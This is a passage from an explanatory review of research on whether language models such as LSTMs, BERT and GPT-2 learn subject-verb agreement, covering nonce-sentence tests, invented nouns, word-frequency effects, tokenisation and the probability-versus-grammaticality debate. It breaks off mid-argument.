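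| The authors that the ministers like **laugh** | right | wrong | right | 50% | 73% | 80% |

The LSTM averages about 50% over the four rows, but it isn't guessing, because a guesser would score about 50% in every row. The LSTM scores 83%, 51%, 18% and 50%, which looks like a noisier version of the 100%, 50%, 0% and 50% that a model would score if it followed the nearest noun half the time and otherwise chose the singular. If the LSTM had to get both versions of a mismatched pair right, it could pass at most 18% of the pairs.

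The labelled LSTM averages 58%, only slightly better, but its errors have different causes. On the two rows where "always singular" fails, it gets 63%, against 34% for the plain LSTM, so it has largely lost the preference for singular verbs. On the two rows where agreeing with the nearest noun gives the wrong verb, it gets about 42%, against 35%. Learning grammatical roles reduced the preference for singular verbs much more than it reduced the tendency to agree with the nearest noun.

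None of these rows can show whether a model simply agrees with the first noun, because the first noun is always the subject. The other verb in the same sentences, "likes" or "like", can show this, because a model that follows the first noun always gets that verb wrong when the two nouns differ in number. The plain LSTM gets it right 86% of the time and the labelled one 89%, so these networks were not simply agreeing with the first noun.

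## Can a model pass by knowing which words go together?

A model can also pick the right verb form without using any grammar, by relying on familiar word pairings. In "the dogs in the park bark", for example, it can match "bark" with "dogs". This usually works in ordinary text, because people mostly write about things doing what they normally do.

The 2016 Wikipedia test couldn't rule out that models pass by knowing which words go together. There was some reason to suspect this, because Bernardy and Lappin had found in 2017 that recurrent networks handle long-distance agreement better with rich representations of individual words. Gulordava and colleagues therefore tested LSTMs on nonce sentences in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. The idea comes from Noam Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which English speakers accept as grammatical even though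 it is nonsense.

### How to build a nonce sentence

Gulordava and colleagues started from treebanks, which are collections of sentences annotated with each word's category, its grammatical form and the word it depends on. They then took these steps:

1. A program searched for patterns in which two words always match in number and at least three words stand between them. Each pattern needed at least 10 singular and 10 plural examples.
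2. The program replaced every noun, verb, adjective, adverb, name and numeral with a random word of the same category and form, so a plural noun could only give way to another plural noun. It did this nine times for each sentence.
3. It left words such as "the", "that" and "for" alone. It also avoided replacements that the treebank used as a different category more than 10% of the time, because many English words, such as "needs", can be either a noun or a verb.

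"It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model should still prefer "finds" to "find".

The researchers trained LSTMs on Wikipedia text in four languages and compared them with three weaker methods. The first always picks the form more common in the training text. The second is a 5-gram model, which relies on counts of word sequences. The third is an LSTM that can see only the last four words. Each cell of the table gives the percentage correct on original sentences, followed by the percentage correct on nonce sentences.

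| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of original sentences | 119 | 41 | 373 | 442 |
| Commoner form | 54.6 / 54.1 | 65.9 / 42.5 | 67.8 / 63.1 | 60.2 / 54.0 |
| 5-gram model | 63.9 / 52.8 | 63.4 / 43.4 | 72.1 / 61.7 | 73.5 / 56.8 |
| LSTM, last four words | 81.8 / 78.0 | 70.2 / 58.2 | 90.9 / 77.5 | 91.5 / 85.7 |
| LSTM, all words | 92.1 / 85.5 | 81.0 / 74.1 | 94.7 / 80.8 | 96.1 / 88.8 |

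On nonce sentences, the 5-gram model's accuracy falls to within three points of the score for always picking the more common form, so stored word sequences are almost useless there, as intended. The full LSTM loses 7 points in Italian, English and Russian and 14 in Hebrew, but still scores well above both the 5-gram model and that baseline.

The LSTM limited to four words of context is a tougher comparison. The full LSTM beats it by only about three points on nonce sentences in Hebrew and Russian. When exactly three words separate the two words that must agree, the first is still within the four-word context, and the average separation in Hebrew was only 3.6 words. The nonce sentences are a good test of whether a model needs familiar word pairings, but many of them don't require a long memory.

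### A small English sample and a comparison with people

The English average combines two patterns with opposite results. In one, a clause separates the subject from its verb. In the other, two verbs joined by a word like "and" must match, as in "presents ... and states". The reported averages imply 25 original sentences of the first kind and 16 of the second. Replacing the words lowered accuracy across a clause from 89.6% to 68.7% but raised accuracy on joined verbs from 67.5% to 82.5%. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the low original score on joined verbs to sentences such as "if you have any questions or need/needs", where "needs" also works as a plural noun. Replacing the words removed some of that ambiguity. The English average therefore fell by only 7 points, while accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell by 21, though that figure comes from only 25 original sentences.

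Accuracy on the same clause pattern in Italian fell by less than a point. The researchers suspect that English is harder because its words have fewer endings and more often belong to more than one part of speech.

For Italian, they also asked native speakers on a crowdsourcing site to choose between the two forms. Each sentence got about 9.5 judgments on average.

| Italian pattern | People, original / nonce | LSTM, original / nonce |
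|---|---|---|
| Noun, clause, verb | 97.0 / 92.3 | 93.3 / 92.5 |
| Verb, object, "and", verb | 94.0 / 86.8 | 83.3 / 78.5 |
| Noun, prepositional phrase, participle | 87.1 / 73.4 | 77.8 / 71.1 |
| Noun, prepositional phrase, adverb, adjective | 91.5 / 79.4 | 98.5 / 76.9 |
| All eight patterns | 94.5 / 88.4 | 92.1 / 85.5 |

Italian speakers lost 6.1 points of accuracy when the sentences stopped making sense, and the LSTM lost 6.6. A drop of this size doesn't prove that the LSTM had no agreement rule, because Italian speakers know the rule and their accuracy fell almost as much.

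### What a drop can mean

One way to think about the drop is to split the model's preference for the correct form into two parts:

preference = *g* + *w*

Here *g* is the effect of grammatical information and *w* is the effect of associations between particular words. In normal sentences, *w* usually favours the correct form. Replacing words at random makes *w* as likely to favour the wrong form as the correct one, but doesn't set it to zero. For example, a random noun before the verb may happen to go well with the wrong form.

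Suppose that *w* in nonce sentences follows a bell curve centred on zero. The model will then be right 50% of the time if *g* is zero, 84% if *g* equals the curve's standard deviation, and 98% if *g* is twice that. A score of 84% could therefore come from a model that applies grammatical information to every sentence, but in which word associations sometimes outweigh it. It could equally come from a model that has the rule for some structures and guesses on the rest.

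A drop in accuracy on nonce sentences shows that word associations affect the model's answers. If accuracy stays well above the baselines, something else affects them too. That could still be a positional shortcut, so nonce sentences also need attractors. In Italian, both people and the LSTM became less accurate as attractors were added, and accuracy fell faster in nonce sentences. Gulordava and colleagues concluded only "tentatively" that their networks build abstract grammatical representations.

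### BERT with attractors and no meaning

Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, tested BERT on nonsense sentences built on Marvin and Linzen's sentence structures. They generated 10,000 sentences per structure, such as "the gift in the origins reflects", and gave any noun between the subject and verb the opposite number from the subject. BERT usually did almost as well as on meaningful sentences when there was no such noun. It fell close to chance when a prepositional phrase, a subject relative clause or an object relative clause separated the subject from the verb.

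This is much worse than the result Goldberg got on the 2018 nonce sentences, where BERT did fairly well. The older set has fewer attractors and mixes structures together, which probably explains much of the difference.

The size of the drop in accuracy is harder to judge, because the meaningful and nonce sentences differ in more than meaning. In half of Marvin and Linzen's sentences with an intervening noun, that noun matches the subject in number, whereas in the nonce sentences it never does. BERT scored 85% in Goldberg's test when a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb. If it got every matching sentence right, it scored only 70% on the mismatched ones, and 70% would be the right figure to compare with its near-chance score on the nonce sentences.

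The nonce set may also contain errors. Of the nine example sentences the paper prints, one contains "the cage examine", and another, about "the bombings that the tune picks", marks the singular "flows" as correct. Both sentences have an object relative clause. These errors may be only in the paper's table, and BERT also failed on two structures whose examples have no such errors.

The most informative part of the study replaces one word at a time in real Wikipedia sentences. If BERT relied on pairs like "dogs" and "bark", replacing either word should lower accuracy by a similar amount. In sentences with an attractor, replacing the subject had little effect, but replacing the verb, or words close to it in the intervening clause, could lower accuracy a lot. BERT therefore seems to depend less on which subject goes with which verb than on familiar wording just before the verb. Some of the drop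 from replacing the verb may come from rarer verbs, since *Language Model Behavior* cites error rates above 30% for infrequent verbs in nonce sentences.

Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau suggest that BERT uses a variety of heuristics tied to particular words. They don't conclude that BERT has no grammar. Linguists who work in construction grammar think human grammar itself ranges from fully abstract patterns to patterns tied to specific words, and BERT's behaviour could be consistent with this view.

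### People with the same kind of nonsense

A follow-up by Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022), *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, tested people on similar sentences. It used nine structures, with 30 meaningful and 30 meaningless items for each. American English speakers saw both versions of a sentence, such as "the admissions sing" and "the admissions sings", and picked the more acceptable one. The final data included 270 people.

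People did worse on meaningless sentences in every structure except the simplest, where the subject comes right before its verb. Their accuracy tended to drop most in sentences with attractors. It also dropped in complex sentences with no attractor before the verb, such as those that test "like" in "the author that the mechanics like smiles".

Many of the structures that were hard for people were also hard for BERT. Human accuracy statistically accounted for 61% of the variation in BERT's accuracy across the meaningful structures (R² = 0.61) and 65% across the meaningless ones. The size of the human drop in accuracy from meaningful to meaningless sentences accounted for 52% of the variation in BERT's drop. These estimates are imprecise because each is based on only nine data points.

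BERT lost more overall, particularly where there was an attractor. People lost more on verbs inside an object relative clause, where BERT can get the number from the noun next to the verb. The comparison slightly favours people, because the researchers removed participants who performed at chance but kept BERT's scores on every structure. Even so, human agreement does not seem completely independent of meaning. Other research examines agreement errors in human reading, which raises the separate question of whether such errors are evidence against having a rule.

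### Problems with replacing words

Replacement can go wrong in at least three ways, besides leaving chance associations in place.

Nonce sentences, made by replacing words with random ones, can have a second grammatical reading. One Italian item translates word for word as "orchard of rules truly pedestrian". The test counts only the singular adjective, describing the orchard, as correct, but the plural is also grammatical if the rules are pedestrian. Both the LSTM and the participants preferred the plural, which was scored as an error. In English, BERT did badly on nonce versions of "the boy knows the girls play", apparently because it treated "the girls" as the object of "knows" or the start of a longer noun phrase. When Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau added "that" after the first verb, BERT succeeded. BERT had failed to find the clause, so its errors are little evidence about whether it can match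 a verb to a subject it has found. The follow-up study with people excluded words that a dictionary database lists as both nouns and verbs.

Replacing words can also introduce errors unrelated to agreement. "It stays the shuttle" is odd partly because "stay" doesn't normally take an object. *A systematic comparison of methods for low-resource dependency parsing* (2019), which adapts the method to produce extra training sentences, includes the example "He wore a umbrella from the library", where "a" should be "an". *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) addresses this by only using replacements that already occur in the same syntactic context, so a verb without an object can't replace one that has an object. It also adds rules specific to each of its five languages.

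Finally, the sentences are very improbable. The LSTMs of 2018 never ranked either verb form as the most likely next word in a nonce sentence, and usually gave a higher probability to some common word that fitted better. The test therefore compares two small probabilities in a kind of context that was rare in the training data. Both forms follow the same words, so comparing them corrects for anything that lowers both probabilities equally. It doesn't correct for an odd context that leads the model to misread the structure, which can make it fail. Success on nonce sentences is therefore stronger evidence than failure.

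### Nouns the model has never seen

Even a perfect nonce sentence uses real nouns. "Ideas" appears next to "these", "many" and "are" thousands of times in a model's training data, so the model may have learned separately for each noun which verb forms follow it. It can't have done this for a noun that wasn't in its training data.

The classic version for people dates from 1958. Jean Berko told children "This is a wug", showed them two of the creatures and asked them to complete a sentence with the plural. *This is a BERT. Now there are several of them* (Haley, 2020) turned this into an agreement test. After "This is a bik", BERT had to choose between "laugh" and "laughs" to complete "the biks ...". Haley used 24 invented nouns in each of five languages and placed the verb directly after the subject.

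English BERT scored 100% with real nouns, 87% with invented ones, and 90% when the introductory sentence came before the invented ones. German models scored 70% to 80% with invented nouns, and French models 89% to 99%. The introduction did not reliably help, and in several cases accuracy fell slightly. The models seem to have mostly guessed a noun's number from its spelling or its article, which in French always differs between singular and plural. One German model's accuracy on real nouns fell from 100% to 79% when the nouns lost their capital letters.

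Some of the errors come from how BERT splits words into tokens. A Dutch BERT model could not split four of the 24 words into known pieces, so it treated them as unknown. Without those words, its accuracy rose from 85% to 93%.

Later chat models are much better with invented nouns. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked six models and 160 people for the plurals of invented nouns in four languages. In English, Mistral scored 100% and people averaged 84.8%, partly because some people wrote "sungi" instead of the expected "sunguses". Overall, five of the models did about as well as people, but BERT almost always failed, giving answers such as "tree" for the plural of "watellite". However, the task asks only for the noun's plural, not for a verb. *Are formal and functional linguistic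 mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also notes that the task mixes the ability to form a plural with the ability to see that the preceding number word requires one.

### Learning a noun's grammar from a few examples

To remove spelling as a clue, researchers can add a new word to the model's vocabulary as a single token. All of the model's information about the word is then in the word's embedding, the vector that represents it.

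Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, did this with French gender, which usually can't be worked out from a noun's meaning. They made each new noun by averaging the embeddings of a masculine and a feminine noun, such as "bracelet" and "bague" (ring). They then trained the model on a sentence with "le" or "la" before the new noun, letting only the embeddings change, and tested whether it preferred "vert" or "verte" (green) after the noun.

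After one example, an LSTM chose the right adjective 96.5% of the time for masculine nouns and 82.4% for feminine ones. A small transformer needed about five examples. In a similar task, 25 French speakers averaged above 75% and also leaned towards the masculine. The models carried gender from articles to adjectives, which they could not have done just by memorising noun-adjective pairs. But Sukumaran and colleagues are unsure that the models treat gender as a property of the noun. The transformer's embedding for "le" also changed, even when "le" wasn't in the example, so the model may have been adjusting a cluster of words that tend to occur together. None of the tests included attractors.

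Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, went further by removing the grammatical clue from the text. They added two new tokens, written here as "wug" and "wugs", to two Qwen3-VL models, which process both pictures and text. The models had no access to this spelling. In training, "Look at the wug" came with a picture of one imaginary creature and "Look at the wugs" with a picture of two. The captions were otherwise identical, and training changed only the two new embeddings.

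The test then used text alone, with up to three attractors between the new noun and the verb. Both models beat chance at every number of attractors, but they did worse than with real nouns, and their accuracy fell as attractors were added. The smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, averaged 74.4%, compared with 67.4% with pictures of another creature and 69.5% with pink blobs.

No sentence had ever paired "wugs" with a plural verb, so the models must have connected the new word to something they had already learned about plural nouns in general. The embeddings fit this explanation. During training, "wug" moved towards the real singular nouns and "wugs" towards the real plural ones, and both moved further after training on pictures than after training on sentences such as "Several wugs". These models use the same embedding to read a word and to predict it. A picture of two animals probably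 already makes them more likely to predict plural nouns, so learning to predict "wugs" from that picture would pull its embedding towards those of the plural nouns.

The result covers two fairly small models and one language. The subject was also always the first noun in the sentence, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the models share number information across nouns than that they find the subject. The word pairings themselves may help a model acquire such a category. Hobbs and McCoy argue in *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) that regular pairings of nouns with verbs help a learner discover agreement.

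## How much do the scores depend on how common a word is?

Models often get agreement right with nouns they have never seen, so a noun can be very rare without causing errors. Rare verbs are more of a problem. At least three kinds of frequency could affect a model's choice of verb form:

- How common the verb is. A model has seen "makes" far more often than "emphasizes".
- How much more common one of its forms is than the other. In Wikipedia, "combat" appears 102 times as often as "combats", partly because "combat" is also a noun.
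- How often the subject and verb occur together, as "dogs" and "bark" do.

A verb form that is rare in ordinary text is often also rarer than its singular or plural counterpart, and it has appeared with few of the nouns in a test. Sorting a model's errors by word frequency therefore can't show which of these three kinds of rarity caused them. Researchers have to change the training text to find out.

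### Retraining BERT on altered text

Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, trained BERT from scratch on 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, so they could count how often it had seen each word. They tested it on 23,298 of the natural sentences from the 2016 Wikipedia test and on 7.5 million nonce sentences, made by putting 200 nouns and 336 verbs into 56 frames such as "the [subject] of chaperones [verb] a long history". BERT chose the wrong verb form in 3.2% of the natural sentences and 16.8% of the nonce ones.

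If BERT had only memorised which subjects go with which verb forms, it would have to guess when a pair was new. The table compares its error rates, in percent, with those of two simple strategies. A pair is "seen" if its subject and verb appeared together in at least one training sentence.

| | Natural, seen | Natural, unseen | Nonce, seen | Nonce, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more common verb form | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
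| Choose the more common subject-verb pair | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |

BERT did somewhat worse on unseen pairs but still far better than chance, so it must have learned something about grammatical number that carries over from one pair to another.

Wei and colleagues then picked 60 verbs, such as "announce" and "translate", and removed every sentence containing them from the training text. They put back a fixed number of examples of each verb's singular and plural forms and trained a new BERT. They did this nine times, with between 1 and 10,000 examples of each form. These are some of the error rates on nonce sentences, in percent:

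| Examples of each form in training | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4 | 50.1 |
| 10 | 43.7 | 45.1 |
| 30 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| 100 | 20.9 | 23.7 |
| 1,000 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| 10,000 | 15.4 | 14.5 |

With one example of each form, BERT scored at about chance. The 63.4% comes from only 672 sentences. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 100 examples, and after that the error rate fell slowly. A single example could be enough in principle, since an English speaker can tell from "all of the dogs dax" that "dax" is a plural verb form.

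The table also separates the frequency of the verb from the frequency of the subject-verb pair. Among verbs with the same number of training examples (10 or more), BERT's error rate differed by less than three points between pairs it had seen and pairs it hadn't. The larger gap in natural sentences, 3.3% for seen pairs against 8.8% for unseen ones, may therefore arise largely because unseen pairs tend to contain rarer verbs.

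### The pull of the more common form

How common a verb's two forms were relative to each other had a much larger effect. In nonce sentences, the BERT trained on unaltered text was wrong 2.2% of the time when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one. When the wrong form was at least 16 times as common, its error rate was 62.5%, worse than guessing. By comparison, the error rate stayed between 13% and 22% for sentence frames with one to four distracting phrases between subject and verb.

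The most extreme case was "long", which is 490 times as common as "longs". BERT never got "long" wrong and got "longs" wrong 98.5% of the time. Its average accuracy over the two forms was about 50%, almost exactly what it would have scored by always answering "long".

"Long" is mostly an adjective, though, so this comparison mixes up frequency with part of speech. The 60 verbs largely avoid that problem because few of them have other common uses. Wei and colleagues kept one form of each verb at 100 or 1,000 examples and varied the other from 1 to 10,000. Making one form more frequent in training caused BERT to wrongly choose it over the other more often.

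To find out why, the researchers trained two probes. One used BERT's activations at the hidden verb to predict whether the sentence needed a singular or plural verb. The other predicted whether a given verb form was singular or plural. For verbs that were rare in both forms, the probes' combined error rate was close to BERT's own. One would expect this if BERT applied the rule but sometimes failed to learn that, say, "emphasizes" is singular.

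That explanation fails when one form is much more common than the other. The probe identified the number of the rarer form about equally well whatever the ratio of the two forms' frequencies, but BERT still chose the more common form. Wei and colleagues conclude that BERT's behaviour is partly rule-like and partly driven by individual words. They leave open whether BERT has a rule that the frequency of a form overrides, or has no such rule.

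A model could have the rule and still show this bias, because it may be unsure about the subject. Suppose that a model is 90% sure that the subject is singular. Suppose also that a verb's plural form is 16 times as likely after a plural subject as its singular form is after a singular subject. The model should then weigh the two forms like this:

singular form: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

plural form: 0.1 × 16 = 1.6

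The plural gets the higher probability, even though the model applies the rule perfectly and the subject is probably singular. For the singular to come out ahead, the model would have to assign a probability above 94% (16/17) to the subject being singular. A system trained to predict words should take their frequency into account when the subject's number is uncertain. Nonce sentences probably increase that uncertainty, which would strengthen the bias. Wei and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and continued uncertainty about the subject of a simple sentence would still be a flaw in the model.

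### Nouns that do badly for no known reason

Yu, Sie and colleagues (*Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, 2020) ran a similar analysis on nouns. They gave BERT, GPT-2 XL and Transformer-XL six tasks on subject-verb agreement and four on reflexive pronouns, such as choosing between "himself" and "themselves". Each noun appeared in 500 sets of sentences per task.

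The frequency of a noun explained no more than 0.1% of the variation in scores, even though the most common nouns were over 10,000 times as common as the rarest. Wei and colleagues also found that BERT did no better on common nouns. The particular noun did matter, though. A noun with high scores on one task tended to have high scores on other tasks, and often in other models too. In 24 of 30 comparisons between two models on the same task, the nouns' scores had a significant positive correlation.

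This is compatible with the strong effect of verb frequency. The model only has to read the noun, but it has to predict the verb, and a word's frequency directly affects how likely the model is to predict it. Yu and colleagues' scoring also removes the bias towards the more common verb form. They add the margin for "the horse walks" over "the horse walk" to the margin for "the horses walk" over "the horses walks". If "walk" gets an extra 3 bits for being common, the first margin falls by 3 bits and the second rises by 3, so the total doesn't change. Finally, even their rarest nouns appeared about 100 times, and Wei and colleagues' BERT had made most of its progress on verbs by that point.

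It is still unclear why scores differ between nouns. Yu and colleagues added two new words to GPT-2 and BERT, "wug" as a singular noun and "wuz" as a plural, and trained the models on five sentences such as "the wug is [adjective]". With some types of sentence, the models then handled the new words about as well as real nouns. If five sentences are enough, a model should do well on every noun it has seen thousands of times, and scores should hardly differ. Yet they do, which Yu and colleagues call a paradox. They doubt that the models learn a noun's number and later forget it, because that should hurt rare nouns most. Part of the answer may be that the study measured the size of the model's preference rather than its accuracy, so a low-scoring noun doesn't necessarily cause more errors.

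### Rare words in newer models

Some later results suggest that rare words remain a serious problem, while others suggest that they hardly matter. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, sorted agreement sentences by the average frequency of their content words. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, got 96% right with common words and 71% with rare ones. A small GPT-2 trained on 50 million words got 91% and 60%. Letting the models look up similar passages from their training text raised the rare-word scores to 83% for GPT-2 XL and 76% for the small model, narrowing the gap without closing it.

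*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) found much smaller effects in Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models. It rebuilt all 67 of BLiMP's sentence types with common, rare and very rare words, the last of which occur between once in 6 million words and once in 63 million. The very rare words made the sentences much less probable, but the average accuracy of the seven base models fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. The biggest drops came where the correct answer depended on the properties of a particular word, such as whether a verb can be passive ("they were lauded" but not "they were toiled").

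Agreement accuracy mostly held steady as words became rarer, but it improved when a relative clause with an attractor separated the subject and verb. On those sentences, average accuracy rose from 65.5% with common words to about 75% with very rare ones. White and Arase think the common words cause more errors because they include more ambiguous words, such as "bags", which can be a noun or a verb, and more attractors that strongly suggest the wrong form. The 65.5% is surprisingly low for models with up to 72 billion parameters. It comes from whole-sentence scores on randomly assembled sentences, and the same models averaged 82% when asked whether each sentence was grammatical.

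The studies' results differ partly because "rare" means different things in each. In a training text of 10 trillion words, a word that occurs once in 63 million words would still appear about 160,000 times. That is 16 times as often as in Wei and colleagues' highest-frequency condition for BERT. White and Arase took their frequencies from a general word list rather than from the models' training text, so their results don't show how newer models handle verbs seen only ten times in training.

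Researchers can count word frequencies directly when a model is trained on little text. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models trained on either 10 million or 100 million words. On agreement tests, average accuracy was 12.6 points lower for the rarest words than for the most common in the 10-million-word models, and 7.9 points lower in the 100-million-word models. On tests of word meaning, the drops were 31.9 and 29.1 points. Accuracy on agreement therefore depends on word frequency, but much less than accuracy on word meaning does.

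### Which verbs should a test use?

If accuracy varies from verb to verb, a test with three or four verbs may give a misleading score. Newman and colleagues therefore score a large set of verbs in the two ways that their example with "are" and "exist" illustrated. The equally weighted score counts every verb the same:

equally weighted score = number of verbs with P(correct form | context) > P(wrong form | context) ÷ number of verbs

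The model-weighted score counts each verb in proportion to the probability that the model gives it:

model-weighted score = sum of P(correct form | context) ÷ sum of [P(correct form | context) + P(wrong form | context)]

The two can disagree in either direction. Here are invented probabilities from two models after "the keys to the cabinet", with the correct form first:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
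| are / is | 0.4000 / 0.1000 | 0.2000 / 0.3000 |
| exist / exists | 0.0020 / 0.0040 | 0.0040 / 0.0020 |
| gleam / gleams | 0.0005 / 0.0010 | 0.0010 / 0.0005 |
| Score on "be" alone | 1 | 0 |
| Equally weighted score | 1/3 = 0.33 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Model-weighted score | 0.4025/0.5075 = 0.79 | 0.2050/0.5075 = 0.40 |

Model A gets most verbs wrong, but it usually writes a correct one because it mostly uses the verbs it gets right. Model B fails on the verb it uses most, so it usually writes an incorrect one even though it gets most verbs right. The equally weighted score better measures whether a model applies the rule regardless of the verb, while the model-weighted score better predicts how often the model's own text will be correct.

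Real models look more like model A. On BLiMP's agreement sentences, GPT-2 XL scored 91% with the benchmark's own verbs. When Newman and colleagues tested a much larger set of verbs, it scored 75% with equal weighting and 82% with model weighting. On sentences like "the bankers knew the officer smiles", the larger BERT model scored 89% with the usual verbs, 67% with equal weighting and 92% with model weighting. Some of GPT-2's apparent errors may be harmless, because it can't use the words after the verb. For example, "the officer experience" could be the start of "the officer experience is overwhelming".

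A short list of verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. For "the senators that the skater ... are young", the usual test verbs are "like", "hate" and "love", and BERT got "like" wrong. But its most probable verb was "meet", with a probability of 0.20 for the correct "meets" and 0.048 for the incorrect "meet". Even so, when it used that verb, it would choose the incorrect form about one time in five.

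### Errors on very improbable verbs

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026), which mainly studies how number information travels through a model, reports agreement errors in Pythia-70M, a very small model with about 70 million parameters. After "the dogs that the cat sees", Pythia-70M gives "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" 0.00005. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that such errors are common among verbs to which the model gives a low probability and don't occur among the likely ones. They treat the errors as noise and give unlikely verbs less weight.

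This error can reasonably be discounted. The model would write "shoots" here only about once in 14,000 attempts, and its preference is weak, at about half a bit. Training has also done little to correct the model's probabilities for "shoot" in contexts like this, because the word hardly ever appears in them in the training text.

But the fact that dogs are unlikely to shoot doesn't explain why the model prefers the wrong form. As with nonce sentences, the strangeness lowers the probability of both forms, and the rule concerns only the choice between them. Pythia-70M gives "shoot" only 42% of the two forms' combined probability (0.00005/0.00012). An English speaker would find the sentence bizarre and still know that dogs "shoot". The error is therefore evidence against the claim that this model applies the rule equally to every verb, though it's very little evidence about whether the model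 usually writes grammatical sentences. The model may also have lost track of the clause and predicted "shoots" as a noun, the object of "sees".

A better test would be to change "dogs" to "dog". If the ratio of "shoots" to "shoot" rose from 1.4 to, for example, 10, the subject's number would be affecting even this verb, though not enough to make "shoot" the more likely form after "dogs". If the ratio stayed at 1.4, the subject's number would be having no effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov make comparisons of this kind over 367 verbs and weight each verb by −1/ln(*p*), where *p* is the combined probability of its two forms. "Shoot" gets a weight of 0.11, about a quarter of the 0.43 that a verb with a combined probability of 0.1 gets. In Newman and colleagues' model-weighted score, "shoot" would get about 1/800 of that verb's weight. The logarithm keeps "is", "has" and "does" from dominating the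 score while still giving the rarest verbs less weight than common ones.

### When one form is split into more tokens

Frequency also determines how a model's vocabulary divides words into tokens. In Pythia, "go", "goes" and "uphold" are each a single token, but "upholds" is split into "up" and "holds". When two forms of a verb have different numbers of tokens, it is hard to score them fairly. Jumelet and colleagues found that Llama 3, Gemma 3 and the small Goldfish models were more likely to choose the wrong form when the correct one had more tokens.

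Larger models may not solve this. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) estimated how much including a string in the vocabulary as a single token changes its probability. The effect was about as large with 850 million parameters as with 340 million, and it didn't shrink during training. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) found that differences in token length affected scores based on sentence probabilities much more than scores based on the probability of "yes" for each sentence.

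Splitting a word into tokens can also make a test easier. Algayres and colleagues point out that if a plural noun always ends in a separate "s" token, a model can detect a mismatch without recognising the noun. Rare words are the most likely to be split, so this could be one reason models still handle agreement so well with them.

Newman and colleagues kept only single-token verbs, which makes the comparison fair but removes most rare verbs, where a frequency effect is most likely to appear. Wei and colleagues avoided this by training their own BERT, so they could add any verb to its vocabulary. Researchers who test existing models can't do that, but they can report results for split and unsplit verbs separately, or include only verbs whose two forms have the same number of tokens.

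### Controls for a careful test

Besides handling tokens consistently, a test that aims to separate agreement from frequency needs several controls:

- It should count words in the model's own training text where that text is available, and report accuracy by the frequency of the verb and by the ratio between its forms. A single average would hide a verb like "long".
- It should use each verb with both singular and plural subjects. Algayres and colleagues do this by swapping the nouns in "the strategist analyzes" and "the strategists analyze", which produces two ungrammatical sentences. A model that simply prefers the more common noun gets exactly one of the two comparisons right.
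- It should measure any remaining bias. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) compares accuracy on pairs where the correct sentence has the more common tokens with accuracy on pairs where it has the rarer ones. In three standard models, the gap was as large as 13.7 points.
- It should include many verbs, leave out those that often serve as nouns, and report both the equally weighted and the model-weighted score.
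- It should remove other clues to the subject's number. Wei and colleagues examined 600 Wikipedia sentences as possible frames and rejected 381 of them for this reason alone. In "[subject], who thinks roses are red, [verb]", for example, "thinks" already shows that the subject is singular.

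## Does a higher probability for the correct form show knowledge of grammar?

Even a test with all these controls only compares probabilities, and an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. In an example from Futrell (2026), GPT-2 assigns a probability of about 2^−49 to the ungrammatical "snails died the old" and about 2^−55 to the grammatical "the ancient crustaceans expired", a ratio of about 64 to 1. Yet GPT-2 ranks closely matched sentences correctly, making "the keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times as probable as "the key to the cabinets are rusty". Researchers disagree about which of these comparisons is better evidence of whether the model knows grammar.

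### The likelihood objection

A language model learns from text in which ungrammatical sentences are rare. Its preference for "the keys are" over "the keys is" might therefore show only that it has learned what people usually write. The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models (quoted in Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*).

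As part of the evidence, Katzir tested agreement by asking ChatGPT which word better continues "the little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday". ChatGPT chose the common but ungrammatical "are" over the grammatical but odd "destroys". A test of agreement alone would have compared "are" with "is", because "are" and "destroys" also differ in meaning and frequency. But Katzir argues that people can ignore those differences when they judge grammar, and that ChatGPT did not.

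Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object to the use of pairs because people can judge a sentence without seeing a second version of it. If a model's probabilities reflected grammaticality, grammatical sentences should fall above some cut-off and ungrammatical ones below it. For two versions of GPT-3, the best cut-off classified only 60% and 58% of sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The same researchers then tested 13 open models on two sets of sentences and got accuracies between 55% and 61%.

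### Messages and slips

In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) agree that no probability cut-off reliably separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They argue that we should expect this even from a model that has learned the grammar, and that comparing matched pairs of sentences is still sound.

Their argument starts from how text comes about. A writer has a message in mind and usually words it grammatically, but sometimes makes a slip. The probability of a string of words *s* is then a sum over every message *m* that could have led to it, with and without a slip:

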